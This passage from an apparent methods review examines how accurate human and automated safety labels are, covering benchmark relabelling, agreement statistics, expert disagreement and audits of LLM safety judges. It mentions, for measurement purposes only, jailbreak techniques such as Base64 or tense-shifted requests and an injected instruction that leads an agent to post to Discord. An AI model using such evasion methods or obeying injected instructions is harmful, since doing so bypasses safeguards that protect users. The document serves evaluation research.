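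Applying a new policy to old labels can also create apparent errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled several benchmarks under a single policy. It attributes most of the changes to borderline cases and to differences in what the original labellers judged, what each benchmark was for and how it defined its categories. In BeaverTails, for example, a harmful question followed by a refusal can be labelled safe, because the label applies to the question and answer together. A reviewer whose policy also counts the intent of the question would record a missed violation, even though the labeller followed the BeaverTails guideline.

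### Three models review preference labels

Anthropic's Harmless conversations are part of HH-RLHF, a larger dataset that also contains comparisons of how helpful responses are. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the HH-RLHF test set of 8,552 pairs as a whole. For each pair, they found 15 others with similar prompts, then measured how showing a language model each of these labelled examples changed the probability it gave to the human's choice. They flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual results.

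Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that most contradicted it. Its instructions were to report a contradiction only if at least one label was objectively wrong, and to ignore matters of taste. In one pair, a user who has been drinking asks whether they can drive. One response recommends a bus or an Uber, and the other suggests that the user try driving first. The human labeller preferred the second response, and Gemini marked that label as wrong.

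Song and colleagues used Gemini to confirm 191 errors, some of them in the neighbours rather than the flagged pairs. They then gave the same comparisons to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Rule for counting a label as wrong | Errors | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini considers it wrong | 191 | 2.2% |
| At least two of the three models consider it wrong | 118 | 1.4% |
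| All three models consider it wrong | 38 | 0.4% |

The strictest rule leaves a fifth of the errors found using Gemini alone. Gemini reported a contradiction in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%, and all three gave the same verdict in only 48%. When Gemini was run again on 99 comparisons from the training data, it gave the same verdict on 90.

The models reviewed only the most suspicious pairs and their neighbours, so none of the percentages in the table estimates the error rate of the whole test set. When Song and colleagues gave Gemini randomly chosen pairs, it marked 18.4% of the labels as wrong, compared with 31.5% for the flagged pairs. At the lower rate, Gemini would mark about 1,570 of the test set's 8,552 labels as wrong. The audit collected no new human judgements, so it is unknown how many of these would be Gemini's own mistakes.

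As further evidence, Song and colleagues report that three models not used as arbiters disagreed with the human label on 73–83% of the errors Gemini confirmed, but on only about 37% of the full test set. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as the paper acknowledges, language models may share preferences that people don't. The same models also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared.

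Repairing the test labels changed a model's measured accuracy even though the model stayed the same. Song and colleagues reversed 142 of the 191 labels and removed the other 49 pairs, which had no clear correction. The accuracy of a model trained on the original data rose from 68.45% to 69.18%. On the 142 reversed pairs alone, it rose from about 31% to 69%. The overall increase of 0.73 percentage points was larger than the 0.51 points the researchers gained on the original test set by repairing the training data. The ranking of two models less than a point apart could therefore depend on who checked the test labels.

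This audit can't separate missed violations from false alarms, because a wrong preference label means someone chose the worse of two responses, which may both be safe or both be unsafe. In the training data, the errors that Gemini confirmed also included preferences for evasive answers, invented facts and responses that stopped mid-sentence, so the 191 test errors may not all concern safety.

### ATBench: a review of every item

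Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had people review all 1,000 trajectories in *ATBench* before its release. A trajectory is a complete record of an AI agent using tools to carry out a task. Each one is labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones are also labelled with the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that resulted. In one example, a hidden instruction leads an agent to post a summary on Discord, a messaging platform, without verifying it.

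Language models wrote the trajectories to match risks chosen in advance, and automatic filters removed those with implausible behaviour or inconsistent labels. Five reviewers from the research team then checked the remaining 1,000. Two people reviewed each trajectory independently, and a third settled disagreements.

| Label | Trajectories | Labels changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
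| Risk source | 497 | 64 | 12.9% |
| Failure mode | 497 | 67 | 13.5% |
| Real-world harm | 497 | 34 | 6.8% |

The reviewers judged 99.5% of the safe-or-unsafe labels to be correct. But they made 165 corrections to the detailed labels in 129 trajectories, so about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories had at least one wrong detailed label. A safe-or-unsafe accuracy rate does not count these errors, which could distort sensitivity calculations for each type of harm.

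Li and colleagues also report that four of the five corrected safe-or-unsafe labels were false alarms and one was a missed violation, which gives the original labels a specificity of 99.2% and a sensitivity of 99.8%. The reviewers checked every item, so these figures have no sampling error for ATBench itself. However, the labels were machine-generated and had already passed a filter, and about half the benchmark is unsafe by design, so the figures are not evidence of how well people label rare violations.

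Like the auditors on Meta's labelling platform, the reviewers could see the labels they were checking. In a separate study, three graduate students labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories themselves. On average, they matched the corrected labels 84.7% of the time for risk source and harm, and 67.3% for failure mode. The review had changed only 13.5% of the failure modes, but the students still disagreed with about a third of the corrected labels in that category. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to failure modes with similar definitions, so many of the differences may not be clear mistakes. Because the students labelled only unsafe trajectories, they did not test the safe-or-unsafe labels.

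### Blind and policy-based reviews of disputed labels

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers re-examined 84 responses where an automated evaluator disagreed with a human labeller about whether the model had been jailbroken, meaning tricked into answering a request it should have refused. The reviewers saw only the request and the response. They overturned 16 of the labellers' 74 "jailbroken" labels (false alarms) and 2 of their 10 "not jailbroken" labels (missed violations), about a fifth of each.

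*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a safety filter, reviews 1,420 cases where the filter contradicted a benchmark's label and reports a very different pattern. The reviewers considered the benchmark wrong in 77% of the cases where the filter passed something labelled harmful, but in only 3% of those where it flagged something labelled safe. They judged the labels against the filter's own written policy, so a label could be wrong simply because the benchmark defined harm more broadly. Accepting their judgments would also make the filter look better at catching violations, since most of its apparent misses would no longer count.

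Both reviews left out the labels on which the person and the automated system agreed, so neither can estimate the labellers' sensitivity.

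## Studies in which several people judge the same output

An accuracy rate rests on the assumption that each output has one correct label. Second reviews usually rest on it too, since changed labels count as corrected mistakes. When several qualified people judge the same output independently and disagree, it is less clear that any of them has made a mistake.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes two situations. In the first, every item has a correct label, such as whether a stated drug dose could kill someone, and a panel of people is the best available way to find it. In the second, the panel's preferences are the standard. For example, whether a reply to a grieving user is warm enough may have no answer apart from what people think of it.

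In safety labelling, a developer can decide which label counts as correct, as in the BeaverTails guideline on false accounts of 6 January 2021. But many policies are too vague to settle every case, and labellers then have to use their own judgement.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

For two labellers, the formula for raw agreement is:

raw agreement = (outputs both mark unsafe + outputs both mark safe) ÷ outputs judged

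Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both adjust this figure for chance:

chance-corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They define chance agreement differently. If the two labellers mark shares q₁ and q₂ of the outputs unsafe, and q is the average of the two, then

chance agreement for kappa = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

chance agreement for AC1 = 2q(1 − q)

Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Two people who mark nearly everything safe would match almost every time by chance, so their kappa can be low even when they agree on most outputs. AC1 assumes that people guess on only some outputs, and on few when nearly all the labels are the same, so its chance agreement approaches zero as violations become rare.

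As an invented example, suppose two labellers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and make their errors independently.

| Base rate | Share each marks unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 93% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 96% | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The labellers are equally good in every row. At a base rate of 1%, they agree on 68% of the unsafe outputs and 96.1% of the safe ones. Overall agreement is 95.8% because nearly all the outputs are safe. Chance agreement is 94.6% for kappa and 5.4% for AC1. Kappa is therefore (0.958 − 0.946) ÷ (1 − 0.946), or 0.22, and AC1 is (0.958 − 0.054) ÷ (1 − 0.054), or 0.96.

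In 10,000 outputs at this base rate, both labellers would flag 68 and exactly one would flag 420. When one labeller flags an output, the other also flags it 24% of the time, compared with 78% at a base rate of 50%. Most of the 420 disagreements are safe outputs that one labeller flagged by mistake. Kappa is low because each flag is less likely to be correct, even though each labeller still catches 80% of violations.

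Neither measure reveals sensitivity. If one of the two labellers were replaced by someone who marks everything safe, raw agreement would rise to 97% and AC1 to 0.97, while kappa would fall to zero. If both labellers marked everything safe, AC1 would be 1 and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). A project that reports only AC1 could therefore appear to improve after replacing a careful labeller with one who marks everything safe without reading it. Reporting how many outputs both labellers flagged, and how many only one flagged, would expose this.

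### Agreement in the Llama 2 report

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used a measure of this kind in Meta's report on Llama 2, an early family of openly available language models. Three labellers judged each response for safety. Agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch, and was lower in batches from models that violated the guidelines more often. For responses from Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, it averaged 0.92 as measured by Gwet's AC2, which extends AC1 to ratings on an ordered scale.

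The base rate alone could produce this pattern. The two labellers in the example would have an AC1 of 0.95 if 2.5% of outputs were unsafe, 0.92 at about 10% and 0.70 at about 44%. These percentages are not estimates of how often the models in Meta's report violated the guidelines, and an ordered scale would give somewhat different AC1 values. Alternatively, responses from the less safe models may have been harder to judge, or different people may have labelled them. Without counts for each batch, a reader can't tell whether the labellers agreed more on Llama 2-Chat because its responses were easier to judge or because so few were violations.

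### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree when judging responses about mental health. They wrote messages from imaginary users, varying the severity of the symptoms and how openly the user described them, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then rated every response independently, without knowing which model had written it. They used eight 5-point scales, including the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI system.

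The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses:

intraclass correlation = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Inter-rater reliability among the three psychiatrists ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556.

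Averaging over more people would raise the correlation further. If a single rater's correlation is r, the correlation for an average of k raters is kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]. At the pooled value of 0.269, averaging nine psychiatrists' ratings would be enough to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability. But a stable average is not necessarily correct, because it could be a compromise between different approaches, and no individual psychiatrist would endorse that compromise.

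Jafari and colleagues say that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The mean absolute deviation, which measures how far apart the ratings were, was 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Their table gives 0.602 for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, slightly higher than the figure for suicidal thoughts, but seven of the ten responses with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm.

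In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally accepted those that would not. Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the model to state explicitly that it was an AI, not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks.

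Their clearest example is the boundaries scale, on which the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while the first psychiatrist's scores averaged 3.82. This gap may be partly due to a fault in the rubric. Level 2 describes a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A response without a disclaimer that sensibly recommends professional help fits neither level. The two psychiatrists had thoughtful reasons for scoring such responses differently, but a rule on whether a disclaimer is compulsory might have removed much of the gap.

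On the harm scales, 5 means no harm, and the psychiatrists' averages ranged from 3.94 to 4.78. When most responses receive similar scores, the variance between responses is small, and the intraclass correlation can be low even if the raters' scores are close. Kappa falls for a similar reason when nearly all outputs are safe. Under the published rubric, the third psychiatrist's high harm scores mean that this psychiatrist saw the least harm, but Jafari and colleagues interpret them as a sign of greater concern. This discrepancy undermines part of their case that a single strict outlook explains this psychiatrist's ratings.

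Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how consistently a psychiatrist would rate the same response. Jafari and colleagues say the results prove that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication with other panels.

### Clinicians with a more detailed rubric

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement on a related task. They work for Spring Health, a mental health company that developed VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. To create reference labels for the test, six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They judged five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it recognised the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The possible ratings were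 "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" and "Not Relevant".

Agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. This is another chance-corrected measure:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Three clinicians each rated five aspects of 90 conversations, which gives 1,350 pairs of ratings to compare. In the published counts, 229 of these pairs (17%) differed. About 72% of randomly matched pairs would have differed, given how often the clinicians used each rating. Dividing 17% by 72% and subtracting the result from 1 gives roughly the published alpha.

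All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. When they differed, the most common conflict was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", at 27.5% of the differing pairs. The rubric makes such conflicts more likely because the most serious failing determines the rating, so a different answer to one of the form's 30 items can move a chatbot from the best rating to the worst.

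| | Psychiatrists | VERA-MH clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Single responses on ten kinds of risk | Whole conversations, focused on suicide risk |
| Rating method | Eight 5-point scales | Four categories, based on 30 specific items |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds | Six clinicians from one company |
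| Spread of ratings | Harm ratings mostly near the safe end | No category above 34% of ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all scales pooled | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Jafari and colleagues also report alpha, so the choice of statistic does not explain the difference. Almost everything else in the table would tend to make the VERA-MH clinicians agree more, but so many conditions differ that we can't tell from this comparison which mattered most. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer may have inflated agreement, and that it is unknown whether people without the same intensive training would agree as often.

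The rubrics also required different kinds of judgement. A clinician can check whether a chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, but rating its empathy from 1 to 5 leaves much more to interpretation. Narrower questions can produce consistent answers, but a high alpha can't show whether the rubric left out something important to safety, such as the cultural context that concerned one of the psychiatrists.

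Figures from other panels, such as OpenAI's 71–77% agreement among clinicians, are also hard to compare with either study without knowing how common each rating was.

### Disagreement as error

Many labelling projects treat disagreement as a fault to remove. The VERA-MH results support this approach, since raters with a detailed rubric and regular feedback reached fairly high agreement, even on a difficult subject. The BeaverTails researchers also agreed with many more of the sampled labels after rejecting the early batches. If the original disagreements had all been deep conflicts of values, feedback would probably have had less effect.

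A developer usually wants to know whether an output breaks its policy, not whether the labellers like the policy. A labeller who applies a personal standard, however reasonable, has answered the wrong question. When labellers disagree, adjudication can show which label fits the policy, or that the policy needs another sentence.

Jafari and colleagues reply that more calibration would not have resolved the disagreement among the psychiatrists, who had already discussed the scales and practised on examples. Longer discussion might have led them to agree because of group pressure, and their ratings would then no longer have been independent professional judgements. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer to find, and one of the psychiatrists said that no objective test exists for a good response.

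Rising agreement does not prove that labels have become more correct. Agreement among the BeaverTails labellers may have risen because they understood the guideline better or because they learned which answers the researchers preferred.

### Disagreement as information

The opposing view is that a single label discards useful information. A majority vote gives the same label to an output that 51% of a panel considers unsafe and one that 99% considers unsafe.

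The best evidence comes from datasets that keep every person's answer. In DICES (2023), 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Jafari and colleagues cite its finding that raters disagreed substantially and that their demographic characteristics predicted the disagreement. Careless mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the DICES ratings, which had three possible answers. Their published parameters imply that two people would give the same answer about 51% of the time when rating the same conversation, and about 46% of the time when rating different conversations, because some answers are more common than others. Knowing which conversation someone had read would therefore help only slightly in predicting their answer. An accuracy rate based on one person's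 DICES ratings would depend heavily on who that person was.

Systematic disagreement can still be a mistake. A group of labellers who misunderstand a slang term will disagree with everyone else in a predictable way. People can also give sensible reasons in an interview for ratings they made because of a gap in the rubric. Even if a developer knows that 40% of people consider an output unsafe, it still has to decide whether that is enough to block it.

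*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, an Apple study by Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), aims to separate three sources of disagreement. Labellers may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the policy's wording may be open to interpretation, or people may hold different views about what is safe. Better quality control can address careless work, and clearer wording can address ambiguity, but neither would settle a conflict over values.

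Oesterling and colleagues fit a separate model to each labeller's decisions. A program first converts every text into a list of yes-or-no features showing which safety-related concepts are present. A simple, readable model then predicts from those features whether the labeller will choose "safe" or "unsafe". Fitting minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the label the person chose. The fitted model approximates the labeller's personal version of the policy.

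Suppose two labellers disagree about answers that mention drug doses. Models of their labelling might show that one flags every mention of a dose while the other flags a dose only when the user seems to be at risk. A project manager could then compare both rules with the written policy. Someone would still have to ask the stricter labeller whether they had misread the policy or objected to it, since both would produce the same labels.

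### How the reference rule changes the score

The choice between these views affects measured accuracy because somebody has to turn the panel's answers into a reference label. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project checks 1,000 outputs. The experts all agree that 20 are unsafe and 930 are safe. For each of the other 50, 40% of the experts consider the output unsafe. A labeller flags 18 of the 20 clear violations and nothing else.

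| Rule for the reference label | Unsafe outputs | Labeller's sensitivity | Labeller's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a very large panel | 20 | 90% | 99.8% |
| Majority of three experts | about 38 | 47% | 98.0% |
| Unsafe if any of three experts flags it | about 59 | 31% | 95.9% |

Under the first rule, none of the 50 disputed outputs count as unsafe. When only three experts judge each output, those who would flag it are sometimes in the majority by chance, so about 18 count as unsafe. Under the last rule, a single objection is enough, and about 39 of the 50 count as unsafe. The labeller's answers are the same under every rule, but between the first and the last, sensitivity falls from 90% to 31% while accuracy falls by less than four percentage points.

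All three rules are defensible. The last might suit a project looking for advice that could contribute to a suicide, where a missed violation is far worse than an unnecessary review. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. They recommend recording each expert's approach and sending the most disputed cases for further human review. A project that keeps the individual labels can also recalculate its accuracy under another rule later.

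### How many people should judge each output

Measuring the range of opinion on each output requires more people per output, which leaves less money for judging other outputs. Pandita, Korn and their colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated this trade-off. They used the patterns in DICES and four other sets of ratings to generate answers for a human panel and two models, one that matched the panel's pattern of answers and one that was deliberately worse. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would let a statistical test tell the two models apart.

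The best design depended on how they scored the models. One score was accuracy, the share of outputs where the model's most common answer matched the panel's. Another was total variation, which compares all the answers:

total variation = average over outputs of Σ |share of model answers in a category − share of panel answers in that category|

In one set of simulations based on DICES, a test using accuracy needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with one person rating each conversation. A test using total variation needed only 500 ratings but worked best with 80 people rating each conversation, so it used only about six conversations.

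In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten. If the aim is only to match the majority, they recommend spending the money on more items rather than more raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, when ranking systems by human ratings on a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

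The simulation assumed that new people rated each item, but in practice the same people rate many items, so a strict rater affects the results for all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by repeatedly sampling raters from DICES, together with all their answers. For a measure similar to total variation, the best number of people per conversation rose from 40 to 100.

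The newer study also reached a different result for accuracy on DICES. Accuracy now required 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 people per conversation, whereas the original simulation required 1,000 ratings with one person per conversation. On a large set of social media comments, one person per comment was still best. The right number of raters therefore seems to depend on the material and the simulation method as well as the score. The researchers say they did not check the original simulation's results by collecting new ratings, because doing so would have exceeded their budget.

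These studies are about how to compare two models, so their results don't apply to finding rare violations. If 1% of outputs were unsafe, a random sample of six conversations would have a 94% chance of containing none. Eighty people could judge a sample with no unsafe outputs and measure the range of opinion on it very precisely, but their labels would provide no information about sensitivity. A project with both aims could have one person label a large sample, then ask more people to judge the flagged outputs and a random selection of the rest. It would then have to weight the results, because flagged outputs would be overrepresented.

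## Human checks of automated safety judges

An evaluation can produce far more outputs than people have time to read. Many researchers therefore use an automated judge to label every output and ask people to label a small sample. If the two sets of labels mostly match, the researchers rely on the judge's labels for the rest. The headline accuracy rate is judge-human agreement, the share of sampled outputs on which the judge's label matches the human one. Researchers who report this share as the judge's accuracy are assuming that the human labels are correct.

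People may check only a very small part of an evaluation. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) used automated labels for 10,500 responses, and one person checked 150 of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers almost always report how often a judge agrees with people, but seldom report the share of real defects it finds. A high agreement rate can hide the violations that a judge misses, just as a high accuracy rate can hide those that a person misses.

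### Agreement on harm and agreement on other labels

Maddula tested how five small open-weight models respond to harmful requests written in unusual ways, for example with digits in place of letters or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string. A simple rule labelled short refusals as safe. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model, labelled nearly all the other responses as harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure or indeterminate. One annotator then labelled 100 responses drawn at random from the full set, without seeing the automated labels. The annotator's label matched the automated one for 93 of the responses.

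Six of the seven disagreements were about whether a model had safely handled a request or failed to understand it. Combining all the labels other than harmful compliance gives a two-by-two table:

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated label: harmful | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Automated label: not harmful | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Agreement on harm alone was 99%. The judge caught 14 of the 15 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 93%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99.8%. The audit therefore does not rule out that the judge misses nearly a third of harmful responses.

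Most of those 15 responses probably came from Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of all the responses that the judge labelled harmful. The judge labelled only 10 of Llama 3.1 8B's 2,100 responses harmful. A random sample of 100 would include about 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and probably no harmful ones. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the judge detects Llama 3.1 8B's rare harmful responses.

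Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, asked judges whether each response refused the request and, separately, whether it gave useful help with something harmful, which they call unsafe compliance. The requests were partly in Chinese or Spanish. Two people labelled 185 of 6,830 eligible responses without seeing the judges' labels, and the researchers settled the few cases that remained unresolved. The table compares these reference labels with those of the main judge, a small Claude model.

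| | Refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the reference label | 182 of 185 (98.4%) | 178 of 185 (96.2%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.921 | 0.780 |
| Positive cases by the reference label | 164 | 15 |
| Positive cases the judge caught | 162 | 14 |
| False alarms | 1 | 6 |

The two agreement rates differ by only about two percentage points, but the judge was much less reliable on unsafe compliance. It flagged 20 responses, 6 of them wrongly. It put the rate of unsafe compliance in the sample at 10.8%, a third higher than the 8.1% found by people. Sensitivity was again 14 out of 15, with the same wide interval.

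Ambiguous cases probably don't explain the judge's errors. The two annotators used the same rubric as the judge and agreed with each other on 182 of the 183 responses where both gave a definite answer on unsafe compliance.

Zhou and colleagues chose refusal as their main outcome after a pilot in which judges agreed on it more often than on unsafe compliance. In the pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance in Gemini's responses from 6.4% to 17.4%. Choosing the more stable measure is sensible, but agreement on refusals doesn't show that labels about harm are accurate, because a response can fail to refuse and still contain nothing useful to an attacker.

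Agreement between two judges can be even less informative. On 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4-mini, the judges agreed 99.2% of the time on whether a response was unsafe compliance. One flagged 5 responses and the other flagged 19, with only one in common, and kappa was 0.081. The human audit included about 46 responses from this model and probably no unsafe ones, so it can't show which judge was right. Agreement will often be highest for the safest models, which also produce the fewest unsafe outputs for testing the judge.

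### Samples that favour difficult cases

Maddula's annotator also labelled 50 responses outside the random sample. Of these, 25 were short refusals that the rule had labelled safe, and the annotator agreed with every label. The other 25 were responses to the prompts that were hardest to read, which the judge had labelled as safe or as comprehension failures. The annotator agreed with only 15 of those labels. Pooling the whole audit gives 133 matches out of 150, or 89%, but that figure depends on how many easy and difficult cases the audit included.

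At least two of the ten disagreements in the difficult group were harmful responses that the judge had labelled comprehension failures. By the published counts, the judge labelled at least 2,697 responses to these kinds of prompt "safe" or "comprehension failure". If the 25 checked responses were drawn at random from that group, two misses would scale up to more than 200, compared with 1,232 responses labelled harmful in the whole study. The paper does not say how the 25 were chosen, and with so few checks the true number could be anywhere from a few dozen to about a thousand. The one miss in the random sample scales up to about 105 across the whole study, also with a wide margin of error. The two samples are therefore compatible, even though their agreement rates, 93% and 60%, look very different.

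In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) audited 240 responses to jailbreak attempts. They deliberately chose difficult cases, including a disproportionate number on which automated judges disagreed. Two of the researchers labelled each response as safe, ambiguous or harmful, then reconciled their differences. The team warns that the proportions in the audit are not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

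The audit compares three automated judges with human labels on the 132 responses that were not ambiguous. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 (78%), Meta's Llama Guard on 102 (77%), and a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark on 88 (67%). These percentages aren't population rates either. If two judges disagree about whether a response is harmful, at least one of them must contradict the human label, so oversampling disagreements lowers the scores. Leaving out the 108 ambiguous responses probably raises them, and the net effect is unknown.

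How the ambiguous responses are counted also affects the evaluation's headline rate. The harmful share of the audit sample would be 24% if they were counted as harmless and 69% if they were counted as harmful. On all 720 responses, the attack success rates from the three judges were 33.3%, 39.6% and 42.9%. These rates may differ partly because the judges have different thresholds for partial compliance, and checking only clear cases would not reveal that difference.

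As with audits of human labels, a targeted sample must be weighted before it can provide error rates. In another of Maddula's checks, a second judge reviewed similar numbers of responses with each of the main labels. The second judge confirmed 44 of 50 "harmful" labels, but Maddula notes that this can't show how many harmful responses the first judge labelled as something else.

### A recalculated miss rate

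Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three AI models on harmful requests in English and Hausa, a language widely spoken in West Africa. The requests varied in tense, since a model that refuses a direct request may still answer a question about how people used to commit the same crime. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 933 of the 1,440 responses unsafe (64.8%). Human experts then checked 270 responses, and the judge matched their labels on 234 (86.7%).

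The paper also reports a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and describes the last figure as "Judge misses 1 in 10 violations". A false negative rate is normally the number of misses divided by the number of unsafe outputs, but the 26 violations that the judge missed are 9.6% of all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The false positive rate appears to have the same denominator, because 10 is 3.7% of 270, and 26 misses plus 10 false alarms account for all 36 disagreements.

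The precision figure makes it possible to reconstruct the table. If the judge correctly flagged h responses and wrongly flagged 10, then

h ÷ (h + 10) = 0.944

which gives about 169. Allowing for rounding, h could be any whole number from 167 to 170. The recalculated table below uses 167.

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's label: unsafe | 167 | 10 | 177 |
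| Judge's label: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

On this reconstruction, the judge missed 26 of 193 unsafe responses (13.5%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 77 safe ones (13.0%). The other possible values of h change neither rate by more than about half a percentage point. The miss rate is therefore about 1 in 7 instead of 1 in 10. The correction to the false alarm rate is larger. Said and Sani conclude that the judge is rarely too strict, but it appears to have flagged about 1 in 8 safe responses.

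Another figure in the paper may be mislabelled. Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 for agreement between the two experts. The reconstructed table gives the same kappa for agreement between the judge and the human labels, and no other possible value of h produces it. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the paper doesn't report how well the two experts agreed.

Said and Sani describe their attack success rates as conservative lower bounds because the judge missed some violations. That is plausible for the overall rate, which the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise from 64.8% to about 70%. But the judge also labelled some safe responses unsafe, and with these error rates it would overstate the rate whenever fewer than about 49% of responses were actually unsafe. In the safest condition, future-tense requests in Hausa to Claude Opus 4.5, the judge labelled 23.3% of responses unsafe,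 and the correction would lower this to about 14%.

These corrections assume that the judge has the same error rates in every condition, which may not be true. In a further check of 150 responses, GPT-4o and the original judge both gave Claude a safety rate of 40%, but for Gemini 3 Pro the original judge gave 26% and GPT-4o gave 18%. Said and Sani suspect that the judge favours a model from its own family. If so, comparing the models requires a separate correction for each.

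If only 1% of outputs were unsafe, about 94% of this judge's flags would be false alarms.

The judge's confidence scores would not have revealed its errors. Their mean was 0.99, which Said and Sani take as a sign that the judge followed the rubric closely. In Maddula's audit, the judge reported high confidence for every response, including those where the annotator disagreed with it.

### Defects that a judge notices but a system ignores

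Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in multi-turn conversations. Human reviewers found nine recurring patterns of defects in one batch, and the automated check had caught two of them, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). The researchers' rough pooled estimate of the capture rate across batches is 18%.

The judge had detected many of the problems. It scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a written note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes on 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming an order or keeping track of the customer's cart. The scoring form had no category for either problem, and 113 of the 114 were recorded under brand voice.

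The judge's scores and notes did not affect whether a conversation passed or failed. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. The low capture rate therefore describes the whole system, not the judge's ability to recognise defects. A validation study that compared only the judge's notes with human labels could have found good sensitivity while the system went on passing defective conversations. People need to check the label that the project will use in its results.

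The researchers work for the company behind the agent, and the study covers only one product. Most of the defects were ordinary service failures, though 2 of the 30 patterns found across all batches concerned safety, including allergies. The test conversations included more difficult situations than normal customer traffic.

Human reviewers also missed defects. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 72. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues attribute seven of the eight disagreements to real defects that one annotator had missed.

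### Estimating the violation rate from human and judge labels

Researchers can also use the human sample to correct the judge's measured rate. Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled calibration set, put them into the Rogan–Gladen formula, and calculate an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. Before calculating the interval, they add one correct and one incorrect label to the counts behind each estimate. A judge that caught 2 out of 2 unsafe outputs would therefore have an adjusted sensitivity of 3 out of 4, or 75%, instead of 100%.

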